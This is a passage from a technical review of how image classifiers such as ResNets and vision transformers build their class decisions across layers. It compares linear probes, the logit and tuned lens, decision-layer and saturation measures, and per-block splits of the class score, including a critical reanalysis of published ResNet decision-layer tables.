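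Probe accuracy also depends on which tokens the probe uses. Raghu and colleagues trained one ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, with a CLS token and another with global average pooling. When each probe used the same vectors as its network's head, accuracy across layers was very similar in the two networks. In the CLS-trained network, a probe on the average of the tokens kept pace with a probe on the CLS token until the last several layers, then stopped improving. Someone who probed only the average would wrongly conclude that those last layers did not make the class easier to read.

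Probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the CLS-trained network but became accurate in the later layers of the pooled ViT, as did probes on single grid positions of a ResNet-50. The pooled ViT and the ResNet have different architectures but the same type of head, so some apparent differences between transformers and convolutional networks come from how the head gathers information.

### From colours to objects

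Probes for the final class can't show what else a layer represents. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled individual neurons with words. For each neuron, they found which of 113,305 pictures activated it most, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to choose the best-fitting of 20,000 common English words. They kept only labels that fitted better than the average for their layer and sorted the words into categories such as colours, textures and objects.

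In four ViTs with twelve blocks each, colours were the most common category of neuron label in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. Nineteen neurons in the first block of the supervised ViT had the label "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, and objects, plants and animals dominated the late ones. The order was the same in ResNet-50, but its middle layers had more neurons for textures and fewer for objects and natural things than those of the ViTs.

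The difference in the middle layers slightly supports the conjecture, but differences in training could explain it. The ResNet learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas the ViT results are an average over four models with larger or different training sets. Three of those four models didn't learn from class labels. The ViTs can use the whole image from their early layers, but this evidently doesn't produce object neurons straight away.

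Neurons that don't respond to objects may also provide evidence for a class. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the ViTs to recognise eight kinds of blood cell, the share of neurons for colours and textures grew. Colour may be much of what distinguishes these cells, so a neuron that responds to it could already contribute to the answer. The shift from colours to objects therefore describes how features become more complex with depth, but not the depth at which a particular decision starts.

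### The network's own head in a ViT

Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to seven ViTs, including ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, the 24-block ViT-L/16, and versions with different training data, an added module or global average pooling. They used five images from each ImageNet class. In all seven, the average identifiability of the right class rose over the blocks for both the CLS token and the patch tokens. The patch tokens varied more.

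In the last block of ViT-B/32, the head ranked the right class first for 61% of the patch tokens, although it was applied only to the CLS token during training. The rate was 67% for ViT-B/16 and 73% for ViT-L/16. This seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that probes on single tokens of a ViT-B/32 performed poorly. The two networks were trained differently, but the size of the probes' training set may also matter. Ten images per class may be too few for a probe to find a direction that the head learned from more than a million images. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about the class.

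To see where the patch tokens got this information, Vilas and colleagues blocked attention among them in ViT-B/32. The share of patch tokens for which the right class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking their attention to the CLS token made no difference. The patch tokens build up class evidence by exchanging information with one another, which a depth profile of the CLS token alone doesn't show.

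Some of the evidence for a class comes from the image's background. The right class could be read from tokens on the object in earlier layers than from tokens around it. But when Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens from the input, the right class still ranked first for 39% of the remaining tokens in the last block, compared with 56% before. An early layer may therefore favour "red fox" because of the snow and undergrowth, before the network has represented a fox.

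Vilas and colleagues also applied the class vectors separately to the outputs of the two halves of each ViT block, the attention step and the small dense network (MLP). For each half, they counted the tokens for which the right class had a higher logit in the output than in the input. For attention, this count exceeded chance in at least part of every network. For the MLPs in ViT-B/32, it stayed below chance except for a peak near the second-to-last block. They conclude that attention makes weaker updates towards the class in many tokens from early on, and that MLPs make strong updates late. If so, a single ViT builds its decision gradually through attention and consolidates it late through the MLPs.

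The count is somewhat biased against early layers because it compares the change a component produces with the whole representation the network will add it to. A small change can have a lower logit than a large representation even if the change points towards the right class. Some of the below-chance results may therefore reflect the size of the changes rather than their direction.

In a CLS-trained network, the MLPs' influence on the tokens' predictions peaks one block before the last. This is because the last MLP processes each token separately, so its changes to the patch tokens can't reach the CLS token. The MLP one block earlier is the last that can affect the classification through the patch tokens. In an otherwise nearly identical network that uses global average pooling, the last MLP can also affect the output through the patch tokens, and the peak moved to the last block.

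### Fine-tuning moves the layer

Training can change how well the class can be read at each layer, even when the architecture is fixed. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 pictures with added blur or noise, then applied the logit lens to the CLS token after each block. "Adversarial" here refers to these common corruptions, not to patterns designed to fool the network.

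Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. The fine-tuned copies started with about the same probability for the right class as the original, and the probability in the copy tuned on the strongest blur rose above the original's in a middle or late layer. After fine-tuning, the right class also reached the highest logit at an earlier layer on average, and this shift was larger for blur than for noise.

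Gao and colleagues averaged this first layer only over pictures that a model got right at some depth. The fine-tuned models get more pictures right, and the additional ones are probably harder, which would tend to make their average later. This choice is therefore unlikely to explain why their average was earlier. A more serious problem is that fine-tuning may have altered the head's weights. The lens would then differ before and after fine-tuning, and the right class could appear earlier without any change in the earlier layers. The results also come from blurred and noisy pictures, on which the original network did badly, so ordinary photographs might show no such shift.

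Even with these reservations, ten thousand pictures were enough to shift the measured layer without any change to the network's architecture. Published ResNets, ConvNeXts and ViTs differ from one another in their training far more than these copies did.

### Where the lens stops working

The lens works on every block of a ViT because each block's output is as wide as the head's input, which is 768 numbers per token in a ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50, the first three stages have fewer channels than the head's input, so W h_l is undefined there. The lens therefore works only on the last three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and can't show whether the decision began earlier. ConvNeXt-Tiny has the same problem because its early stages are also narrower.

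Filling the missing channels with zeros would let the calculation run, but the result would not be meaningful, because channels with the same index in different stages need not correspond. The same problem can arise even when the widths match. VGG-16's first dense layer outputs 4,096 numbers, as many as the head takes, but no residual connection makes their order and meaning match those of the head's usual inputs.

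A tuned lens adds a learned translation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed it for language models, which predict the next piece of a text. For each layer they learned a matrix A_l and an offset c_l that convert its output into the form expected at the end:

z_l = W · LN(A_l h_l + c_l) + b.

They had found the plain lens unreliable even where the widths matched. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. It also systematically favoured some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The final layers of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, averaged over many texts. The tuned lens greatly reduced the plain lens's bias.

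An ordinary probe learns to predict the true label, while the tuned lens learns to match the network's own final probabilities. The lens's training therefore doesn't reward finding class information that has no effect on the output. If the network finally classifies a kit fox as a red fox, training pushes a probe towards "kit fox" and the tuned lens towards "red fox". "Red fox" is the relevant target here because the conjecture is about the network's own decision.

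For the first stage of ResNet-50, A_l would have to turn 256 channel averages into 2,048. Multiplying by the head then gives a 1,000 × 256 matrix, W A_l. If the head's 1,000 rows are linearly independent, as one would expect with 2,048 columns, a suitable A_l can make this product any matrix of that size. The head then no longer restricts the result, and the tuned lens becomes a linear probe trained with the network's predictions as labels. In a ViT-B/16, the head has only 768 columns for its 1,000 classes, so it still imposes some limit. A tuned lens would make early ResNet stages readable, but it would not show whether the head could already use the evidence in them.

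Belrose and colleagues tested the method only on language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, a new head for each layer needs far more weights than A_l. The saving is small for a ViT-B/16, where A_l has about 590,000 weights and a new head has 768,000. The reason to use the method on image classifiers is therefore its training target.

### Even steps that look like a jump

Whichever readout an investigator chooses, the result also depends on the scale. Suppose that a network's margin varies across pictures in a normal distribution, and that its average rises by one standard deviation at each of six layers. Accuracy is the share of pictures with a positive margin, which is

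accuracy = Φ(average margin / standard deviation),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin (standard deviations) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy (%) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 84.1 | 97.7 |

The margin grows evenly, but two of the five steps account for 70% of the rise in accuracy. A graph of accuracy alone would make it seem that the network did almost nothing for two layers and then determined the class between layers 3 and 5. A small change in the average margin affects accuracy much more when many pictures are close to the decision boundary than when nearly all are far from it.

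Running the same conversion backwards, from accuracy to average margin, can make ResNet-50 look like a network that decides early rather than late. The accuracy of Alain and Bengio's probes rises most at the first block of the last stage, from 49% to 59%. If the margins were normal with a constant spread, the average margin would rise by a quarter of a standard deviation there, but by about three quarters at the very first block, where accuracy goes from 1% to 6%. The point halfway between the input and output values would move from block 11 to block 5 or 6. These numbers are rough because real margins need not be normal and the 1% figure is rounded.

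ViT-B/16 shows a similar split without any assumption about margins. *Lab Note* reports that at layer 5, accuracy from the network's own head is about 10% and identifiability is about 95%. Vilas and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 86% for a ViT-B/16 on their images, so accuracy at layer 5 is about an eighth of its final value. Identifiability is 50% by chance, so by layer 5 it has made about nine tenths of the possible gain from 50% to 100%.

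Both figures come from the same logits. An identifiability of 95% means that, on average, about 50 of the 1,000 classes rank above the correct one. A network can reach that score by separating foxes and dogs from lorries and teapots. To reach full accuracy, it must also separate the red fox from the kit fox, which may improve the correct class's rank by only one place. The layer-5 result suggests that this ViT sorts pictures into broad groups early and tells similar classes apart later. Whether this counts as an early decision depends on whether recognising a fox-like animal is part of the decision or preparation for it.

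The law of data separation describes regular progress on a further scale. University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* uses "data separation" for the process in which a network distinguishes two classes, such as cats and dogs, more and more clearly from layer to layer. The law concerns a quantity called separation fuzziness, D, which is the spread of pictures within their classes relative to the spread between the class averages. In many trained networks each layer multiplies it by about the same factor:

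D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0, with ρ below 1.

On a logarithmic scale the steps are equal. If ρ = ½ and D starts at 64, D falls to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 over six layers. About half of the total fall in D happens at the first layer, while the logarithm of D reaches its halfway point at the third. If there are two classes and each is normally distributed, the best possible accuracy is Φ(1/√D), which rises from 55% to 84% and passes its halfway point only at the fifth layer. The same network can therefore be correctly described as changing early, evenly or late, depending on the measure.

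The law appears in plain feedforward networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. These networks are simpler than any in the conjecture. If "gradually" means in equal steps of log D, then basic networks commonly build their decisions gradually too, and this property can't by itself distinguish advanced ones.

No scale is correct for every purpose. Accuracy measures how often a layer would give the right answer, and the margin is convenient because contributions to it can be added. A comparison is safest when it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. For example, if two networks end at the same accuracy and one reaches 40% at an earlier layer, it also reaches the corresponding value earlier on any scale that rises with accuracy. A claim that one network progresses more evenly across layers can reverse when the scale changes,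 so it needs support on more than one scale.

### Controls for probes

Some of a probe's accuracy may have nothing to do with training. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained convolutional network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network, mostly at the first ReLU. Random weights followed by a ReLU produce new combinations of pixels, and a linear classifier can use some of them. Seen alone, these results could suggest that the network built up its answer from the first layer on. Researchers can correct for this by running the same probes on an untrained copy of each architecture and attributing only the difference to learning. Each architecture needs its own copy because random convolutions and random attention will not help a probe equally.

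To test for memorisation, the investigator shuffles the labels on the training pictures and fits the probe again. The probe should perform at chance on new pictures, and its accuracy on the training pictures shows how much it can memorise. If a probe on a wide layer can learn most of the random labels, its training accuracy on the real ones means little. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) used a related control on whole networks. Networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels separated the classes significantly better after their third and fourth convolutional layers. Other networks learned classes all drawn from the same distribution, so they could only separate them by memorising the training set. The paper also notes that a layer without a significant result may still improve the separation by an amount too small for the test to detect.

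Probes on layers of different widths are hard to compare fairly because a probe on a wider layer has more weights. In ResNet-50, a probe on the first stage has 256 inputs after pooling and one on the last stage has 2,048, so the late probe has eight times as many weights. Raghu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the grids of early layers into patches and joining the values in each patch into a longer vector, close in length to the final channel count. This improved accuracy only very slightly over simple pooling, so width is probably not the main reason probes on early ResNet layers do poorly, at least with ten training pictures per class.

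For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio instead gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features from its layer. That was about a quarter of the features in some layers, which had only about 4,000, but about 0.2% in a layer that had 426,320. They acknowledge that this was unfair to the larger layers and that they found no simple fair solution.

A linear probe needs enough training pictures for its number of inputs. If it has at least as many inputs as training pictures, it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. For example, ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes make 10,000 pictures, but the full output of ResNet-50's first stage, before pooling, has 56 × 56 × 256 values, or about 800,000. A probe trained on all of those values could fit the 10,000 pictures perfectly and still classify new ones poorly.

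The number of test pictures matters just as much when the profile is for a single class. With 50 test pictures of a class and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. With five, as in Mahaut and Baroni's probes on ConvNeXt, it is about 22 points. An average over ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so a ten-point dip in that average is real, while the same dip for one class may be noise.

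Probe results also depend on where in a block the probe is placed. Alain and Bengio took a network of 128 dense layers that would not normally train and got it to train by adding a connection that carried the input past the first half. Their probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half, although its weights were not zero. Residual connections similarly carry information around the layers in each block, and a probe on the change those layers compute can miss that information. A fair comparison therefore places every probe after the change has been added to the block's input.

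## When the prediction settles

Probe accuracy is an average over thousands of pictures. It can rise smoothly even if each picture switches from wrong to right in a single block, as long as different pictures switch at different blocks. Detecting these switches requires following each picture separately and recording when its predicted class stops changing.

### Three ways to date a decision

Suppose there is a classifier at each of several layers, numbered 0 to T, and ŷ_l is the class it gives a picture at layer l. The decision layer is the first layer from which the class stays the same for k further layers:

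l*(k) = min { l ≤ T − k : ŷ_l = ŷ_{l+1} = … = ŷ_{l+k} }.

With k = 2, three layers in a row must predict the same class. *When Do Models Actually Decide?* (Lee, 2026) uses this definition and sets the decision layer to T if no such run exists. That class doesn't have to be correct or last until the output.

The first correct layer is the first one at which ŷ_l is the true class, even if the next layer's prediction is wrong. Prediction depth, a measure from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021), is the first layer at which the classifier and all later ones give the network's final class, right or wrong.

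The three measures can disagree completely about one picture. Here is an invented sequence for the red fox:

| Layer | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–7 | 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | orange | lion | kit fox | red fox | kit fox | red fox |

With k = 2, the decision layer is 0 because three classifiers in a row predict "orange" (the fruit), perhaps due to the fur. The first correct layer is 5, and the prediction depth is 8.

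All three measures locate the point in the network where something happens, so they can test whether a decision comes early but not whether it forms gradually. For example, a margin that climbs evenly from −6 to 6 crosses zero at about the same block as one that jumps between the same values halfway through the network.

### Easy pictures settle early

Baldock and colleagues classified each picture at each layer by its nearest neighbours, taking the most common class among the 30 training pictures with the closest representations. They had tried a linear classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it could separate the entire training set after VGG-16's first convolution, so every training picture would have seemed decided there. Nearest neighbours are less accurate until the pictures of a class form a cluster, which is a stricter condition than being linearly separable. A prediction depth from nearest neighbours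 therefore can't be compared directly with a decision layer from linear probes.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 without its dense layers and a plain network of seven dense layers on four datasets of small images, with 250 runs for each combination. In ResNet-18, the average prediction depth was smallest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, roughly the expected order of difficulty. Within each dataset, predictions that settled early were more often correct and more stable across runs with different training images and starting weights.

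Predictions for the same pictures tended to settle early in different architectures, and the agreement was stronger between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 than between VGG-16 and the dense network. A comparison of architectures therefore needs to use the same pictures for every network, since easier pictures alone would make a network's predictions appear to settle earlier.

Less advanced designs can also settle early on easy pictures. *Impatient DNNs* (2016) used a VGG-19, which has a few more layers than VGG-16, with extra prediction layers added partway through. It sorted pictures of bathrooms by the first prediction layer that classified them correctly. The pictures classified correctly at the first of these layers showed white bathrooms with a clearly visible toilet, shower and sink. Bathrooms with unusual wall colours and furnishings were classified correctly only at later layers.

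A correct prediction in an earlier layer can also be lost before the output. Baldock and colleagues picked out 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that settled late when ResNet-18 had not trained on them but early when it had. The nearest neighbours at layer 4 gave the right class for 98% of them, while the full network was right for only 25%. The first correct layer can therefore come long before the prediction depth, although this can't be used directly on new pictures because picking them out requires their labels. Similarly, when the researchers gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, the neighbours of a mislabelled picture in a VGG-16's earlier layers still tended to indicate its original class. They shifted to the assigned label only in later layers.

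Changing only how a network is trained can make its predictions settle in later layers. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer, once in the standard way and once with two changes. The first was a loss that falls to zero as soon as the right class has the highest logit, so training doesn't push the margin wider. The second was a very small learning rate, with all 4,096 training pictures used at every step. With both changes, the average gap between the two logits shrank from 16 to 0.0002, and the training pictures formed accurate clusters only in the last layers. Neither change had this effect alone. Accuracy also fell from 88% to 70%. Since the same architecture consolidated late under one training method but not the other, late consolidation alone doesn't show that the network's design caused it.

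### Decision layers in three ResNets

Lee measured decision layers on full-size ImageNet pictures in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Each network has twelve measuring points, or anchors, numbered 0 to 11. In the two deeper networks, anchors 0 and 1 are in the opening layers, 2 to 10 are spread over the four stages, and 11 is the pooled output that feeds the head. At each anchor, a linear probe takes each channel's average as input. Lee trained the probes on 35,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, about 35 per class, and kept the other 15,000 for validation.

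The table gives the mean decision layer for each value of k, with the share of pictures that never settled in brackets.

| k | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 (1.1%) | 2.86 (0.5%) | 2.64 (0.3%) |
| 2 | 7.40 (43.8%) | 5.51 (17.6%) | 5.60 (10.5%) |
| 3 | 9.24 (74.7%) | 7.84 (63.0%) | 8.02 (62.9%) |
| 4 | 10.00 (86.7%) | 9.10 (79.0%) | 9.02 (77.2%) |

Lee prefers k = 2, because k = 1 accepts too many brief agreements and higher values leave the prediction unsettled for most pictures. With this setting, Lee concludes that ResNet-18's predictions settle later because it has less capacity. Lee also argues that capacity matters more than depth, because predictions in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 settle at nearly the same point on average although ResNet-101 has twice as many layers.

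The pictures also fall into an early group and a late group. In ResNet-50, 39% settle at anchors 0 to 3, and 42% are counted at anchor 8 or later. The abstract of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* gives 39–43% for the early group in the two deeper networks, but the published percentages for that group in ResNet-101 add up to only 33%.

These early decisions are nearly all wrong. In ResNet-50, the settled class is wrong for 98% of the pictures that settle at anchor 0, 92% at anchor 5, 46% at anchor 7 and 7% at anchor 9. At anchors 0 to 3, the error rate is above 90% in all three networks. Calculations from Lee's tables show that 51% of ResNet-50's pictures settle at anchor 5 or earlier, and about 96% of those settle on a wrong class. Yet the complete network classifies 76% of pictures correctly, so for at least a quarter of all pictures, its final choice differs from the class that "settled"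 early.

Lee also tried stopping the computation as soon as a prediction settled. This cut ResNet-50's computation time from 49 to 29 milliseconds, but its accuracy dropped from 76% to 35%.

Baldock and colleagues found instead that early predictions are more reliable, but most of the difference comes from how the two measures are defined. A low prediction depth means that the prediction reached its final class early and never changed again, whereas a low decision layer requires only three agreements in a row. In ResNet-50, the probes' prediction changes 6.6 times on average over the eleven steps from anchor 0 to anchor 11, so a run of three agreements is often followed by another change.

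Even poor probes can agree at anchors 0 and 1, because they work from closely related numbers. These anchors are the first convolution and the pooling step shortly after it. A crude property such as the picture's overall colour could be enough to give the same wrong class three times, whereas three random guesses among 1,000 classes would coincide about once in a million times. The probes get little other useful information from these layers. At anchor 1 of ResNet-50, the average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class) is 6.78, compared with 6.91 (ln 1,000) for spreading the probability evenly over all 1,000 classes.

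Some of this weakness probably comes from the probes rather than the layers. Lee tested whether dividing each probe's logits by a constant improved its probabilities. At anchor 3 of ResNet-50, the best constant was 0.14, so the logits were about seven times too small, as one would expect from a probe that had not finished learning. A second sign appears at anchor 8, the end of stage 3, where Alain and Bengio's probes on a ResNet-50 classified 49% of pictures correctly. In Lee's tables, only 7.5% of pictures have any correct run of three that begins by anchor 8. Requiring a run explains some of this gap, but probably not most of it, because a picture classified correctly at anchor 8 should usually stay correct in the last stage.

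### The same results, averaged differently

Lee's ranking of the three networks depends heavily on the pictures that never settle. With k = 2, a run must begin at anchor 9 or earlier. A picture that reaches its final class at anchor 10 and keeps it has only two agreements, so it counts as never settled. Lee assigns all never-settled pictures to anchor 11 and notes that this is a fallback, not a sign of late settling, but the means include it.

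The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate the means in other ways. In this table, the figures with one decimal place are calculated from those percentages, and the others are Lee's. All runs use k = 2.

| Measure (mean anchor) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision layer, never-settled pictures counted as 11 | 7.40 | 5.51 | 5.60 | ResNet-18 |
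| Decision layer, never-settled pictures left out | 4.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 | ResNet-101 |
| First correct run, pictures without one counted as 11 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.4 | ResNet-18 |
| First correct run, pictures without one left out | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.6 | ResNet-101 |
| First correct layer | 9.48 | 9.05 | 9.00 | ResNet-18, narrowly |

ResNet-18 settles latest of the three networks if unsettled pictures count as 11, but ResNet-101 does if they are left out. For correct runs, leaving them out reverses the whole order. The first correct layer differs only slightly between the networks, and accuracy may explain part of that difference. If pictures that no probe gets right also count as 11, ResNet-18 probably has more of them, since its final probe reaches 65% accuracy, compared with 73–75% for the other two.

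Leaving out the pictures that don't settle is no fairer than counting them as 11, because the 56% that settle in ResNet-18 and the 90% that settle in ResNet-101 are unlikely to be equally difficult. A better summary is the share of pictures that have settled by each anchor, which doesn't require inventing a value for the rest. By anchor 5 the shares are 32%, 51% and 46% for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and by anchor 9 they are 56%, 82% and 90%. ResNet-18 has the lowest share at every anchor, which agrees with Lee's conclusion about that network. ResNet-50 has a higher share than ResNet-101 up to anchor 5 and a lower share afterwards.

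Raising k makes the problem with the means worse. ResNet-50's mean rises from 5.51 at k = 2 to 9.10 at k = 4, but this isn't evidence that its decisions come later. At k = 4, only 21% of its pictures settle, and by the same arithmetic they settle at about anchor 2 on average. A run of five agreements can't begin after anchor 7, so any decision made later than that is recorded as 11.

One bad probe could also be responsible for much of ResNet-18's late mean. Its probe at anchor 9 has a log loss of 6.26, close to guessing, compared with 2.98 for ResNet-50 and 1.97 for ResNet-101. Every run of three that begins at anchor 7, 8 or 9 includes anchor 9, so if the probe there is poor, most pictures that would have settled late have no valid run, and the rule assigns them to 11. Lee attributes the odd result to lower accuracy at this layer. However, the rescaling meant to improve the probe's probabilities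 raised its loss to 6.70, which suggests that something went wrong in fitting it. ResNet-18's loss falls to 0.92 at the next anchor. This probe should be retrained before anyone attributes the 7.40 to limited capacity.

In all three networks, the share of pictures that have begun a correct run jumps at the start of the last stage. By anchor 8, it is only 6% in ResNet-18, 8% in ResNet-50 and 9% in ResNet-101. At anchor 9, the first block of the last stage, it rises to 19%, 55% and 68%. This looks like late consolidation in all three, and Lee interprets it that way. But the weak early probes must exaggerate the consolidation, because the accuracy Alain and Bengio measured on ResNet-50 rose by only 10 points at the same block.

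The three networks are versions of one design that differ in size and type of block, so these results don't rank architectures from basic to advanced. The anchors also fall at different relative depths in different networks. For example, anchor 8 comes after 13 of 16 blocks in ResNet-50 and after 30 of 33 in ResNet-101. If the ranking of three such similar networks changes with how unsettled pictures are treated, a difference in mean decision layer between a ResNet and a vision transformer would count for or against the conjecture only when it held under the same changes in treatment.

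### Settling without a decision

Vision transformers allow a version of this measure without trained probes, since their own classification head can be applied to the output of every block. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, applied the logit lens to the CLS token of the 24-block ViT-L/16. They defined the saturation layer as the layer from which the top-ranked class no longer changes, which is the prediction depth measured with a different classifier. They also defined a saturation layer for each of the classes ranked second to fifth.

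The classes tended to settle in the order of their final rank, so "red fox" would usually become fixed in first place before "kit fox" became fixed in second. To measure the tendency, Lioubashevski and colleagues compared every pair of ranks for each picture:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that settle in the expected order and D the number that don't, including pairs that settle at the same layer. Perfect order gives 1. The ViT's average over 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.149, and the value was positive for 59% of them. Shuffling the layers at random 1,000 times never produced so high an average, so the order is real, but it is far from strict.

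The study can't show how early a ViT usually settles, because it included only pictures whose top class was fixed within the first 85% of the network, or by about block 20. It also doesn't compare the ViT with a convolutional network.

The paper's most useful result for the conjecture comes from a language model. Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the measurement on GPT2-XL, which ranks possible next words instead of classes, and on a copy with random weights. The average τ was 0.187 for the trained model and 0.082 for the untrained copy, a value still significantly above what shuffling gave. In the 2025 version of the paper, they describe ordered settling as apparently intrinsic to the transformer architecture.

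An untrained network has not learned to classify images, so the order in which its ranks settle must have another source. Residual connections could explain it. If every block adds a random change of about the same size, each new change is a smaller part of the growing sum, so the ranking becomes harder to disturb with depth. The top rank would also tend to settle first, because the average gap between adjacent ranks among many random scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/rank. The gap between first and second place is about four times the gap between fourth and fifth, so late changes that are too small to alter the top class can still reorder the classes below it. Lioubashevski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

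They propose instead that a transformer works on one rank at a time and then switches to the next, and they see this as evidence against the idea that layers refine a prediction gradually. To support this, they took one picture's representation at its saturation layer and inserted it into the following layer for a second picture. The two pictures had the same final class, but their predictions normally settled at least five layers apart. After the insertion, the second picture's prediction often settled at once. This almost never happened when the inserted representation came from before the saturation layer.

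Ordered settling is compatible with a gradual build-up of evidence, and the experiment's result can be explained without a switch. A representation from after the saturation layer already ranks the shared class first. Later blocks did not change that ranking in the original picture, so they may well not change it in the experiment either. The change is also abrupt partly because it is measured by rank, since even a steadily rising margin changes the top-ranked class at a single block.

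The untrained result matters more for comparisons between architectures than the dispute about mechanism. A network with residual connections could appear to settle earlier than one without them partly because its sum becomes harder to change, regardless of what it has learned. Lioubashevski and colleagues ran the untrained test only on a language model, so the effect may differ in size in an image classifier. As with probes, an untrained copy of each architecture would provide the baseline needed to account for this effect. For decision layers, this baseline would be especially informative at the first few anchors, where random filters also preserve information about a picture's colour and could produce many of the same early, stable and wrong predictions.

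## How much each layer adds to the class score

The decision layer identifies a position in the network for each picture, but it doesn't measure how much each layer adds to the class score. In a residual network, researchers can measure this by splitting the class score into one term per block and comparing the terms.

### Splitting the score

Putting the sum x_0 + f_0(x_0) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}) into the classifier head gives

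z_c = b_c + w_c · x_0 + Σ w_c · f_l(x_l), for l = 0, …, L−1.

The term w_c · f_l(x_l) is block l's direct contribution to the logit of class c. It excludes any effect the block has through later blocks. The running total of these terms after each block equals the logit lens output at that block, apart from a difference in normalisation.

A block that adds 5 to every logit has a large direct contribution to each class, but it changes no probability. The margin avoids this problem. If t is the true class and r the highest-scoring rival, block l contributes

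c_l = (w_t − w_r) · f_l(x_l).

Suppose the final logit is 14 for red fox and 11 for kit fox, and the last block added 6 to the red fox logit and 5 to the kit fox logit. That block contributed 43% of the red fox logit but only a third of its margin over kit fox.

The margin has its own bias, because it leaves out a block's contribution to ruling out lorries when the closest rival is a kit fox. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which traces features through ViTs, instead measures the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. This score includes how well a block separates foxes from lorries. If a ViT sorts pictures into broad groups early, as its rank scores suggest, this score will attribute more of the decision to early blocks than the margin does.

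In a ViT with a CLS token, f_l is only the change that block l makes to that token. Changes to the patch tokens have a direct contribution of zero, even if they affect the CLS token in later blocks. In a network with global average pooling, the investigator first averages f_l over all positions. Averaging is linear, so the terms still add up to the score.

### Normalisation and stage changes

ConvNeXt and most ViTs normalise the last representation before the head:

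LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / s(x) + β,

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in x, and g and β are learned. Only s(x) prevents an exact split, because it depends on all the blocks together. If the investigator holds s at the value it had for the picture in question, the rest is linear, and block l contributes

c_l = (w_t − w_r) · [g ⊙ (f_l − mean(f_l))] / s.

The same s divides every term, so it doesn't affect each block's share of the total. But a block that lengthens the representation without favouring any class raises s, which shrinks the margin. Its own term is zero, so its share doesn't reflect this influence.

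In a network with stages, this simple split can separate only the blocks after the last stage change, for the same reason that the logit lens works only there. ConvNeXt-Tiny has separate terms for three of its 18 blocks and ResNet-50 for three of its 16, whereas ViT-B/16 has them for all twelve. Everything before the last stage is combined into one term. If that term made up 40% of ResNet-50's margin, the split would not show whether the evidence came from block 1 or block 13.

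Splitting the class score across more than one stage requires carrying each earlier term through the stage change. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) does this for staged transformers. Its algorithm works backwards from the final representation through every linear operation, including the step that merges neighbouring patches, and stops at nonlinear ones. ConvNeXt's stage changes are a normalisation and a convolution, so the same approach should work there.

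The class score is harder to divide among the layers of ResNet-50 because a ReLU follows each addition. An investigator can record which channels the ReLU sets to zero for a given picture and delete the earlier terms in those channels. In the earlier example of a channel that holds 1, receives −3 and then receives 2, the ReLU erases the first two numbers, and the block that added 2 gets credit for the whole result. The ReLU tends to shift credit towards later blocks in ResNet-50, and this doesn't happen in ConvNeXt or a ViT.

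### Two summaries of a profile

A list of contributions answers both parts of the conjecture, but each part needs its own summary. The centre of mass gives the average position of the contributions:

centre = Σ l·c_l / Σ c_l,

with the blocks numbered from 1. The effective number of layers measures how widely the contributions are spread. If p_l = c_l / Σ c_l is block l's share, then

effective number = 1 / Σ p_l².

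It equals the number of blocks when all contribute equally, and 1 when a single block contributes everything. Here are both summaries for four invented networks with four blocks and a total margin of 10:

| Contributions | Centre of mass | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 3.33 |
| 0, 0, 1, 9 | 3.9 | 1.22 |
| 6, −4, −2, 10 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

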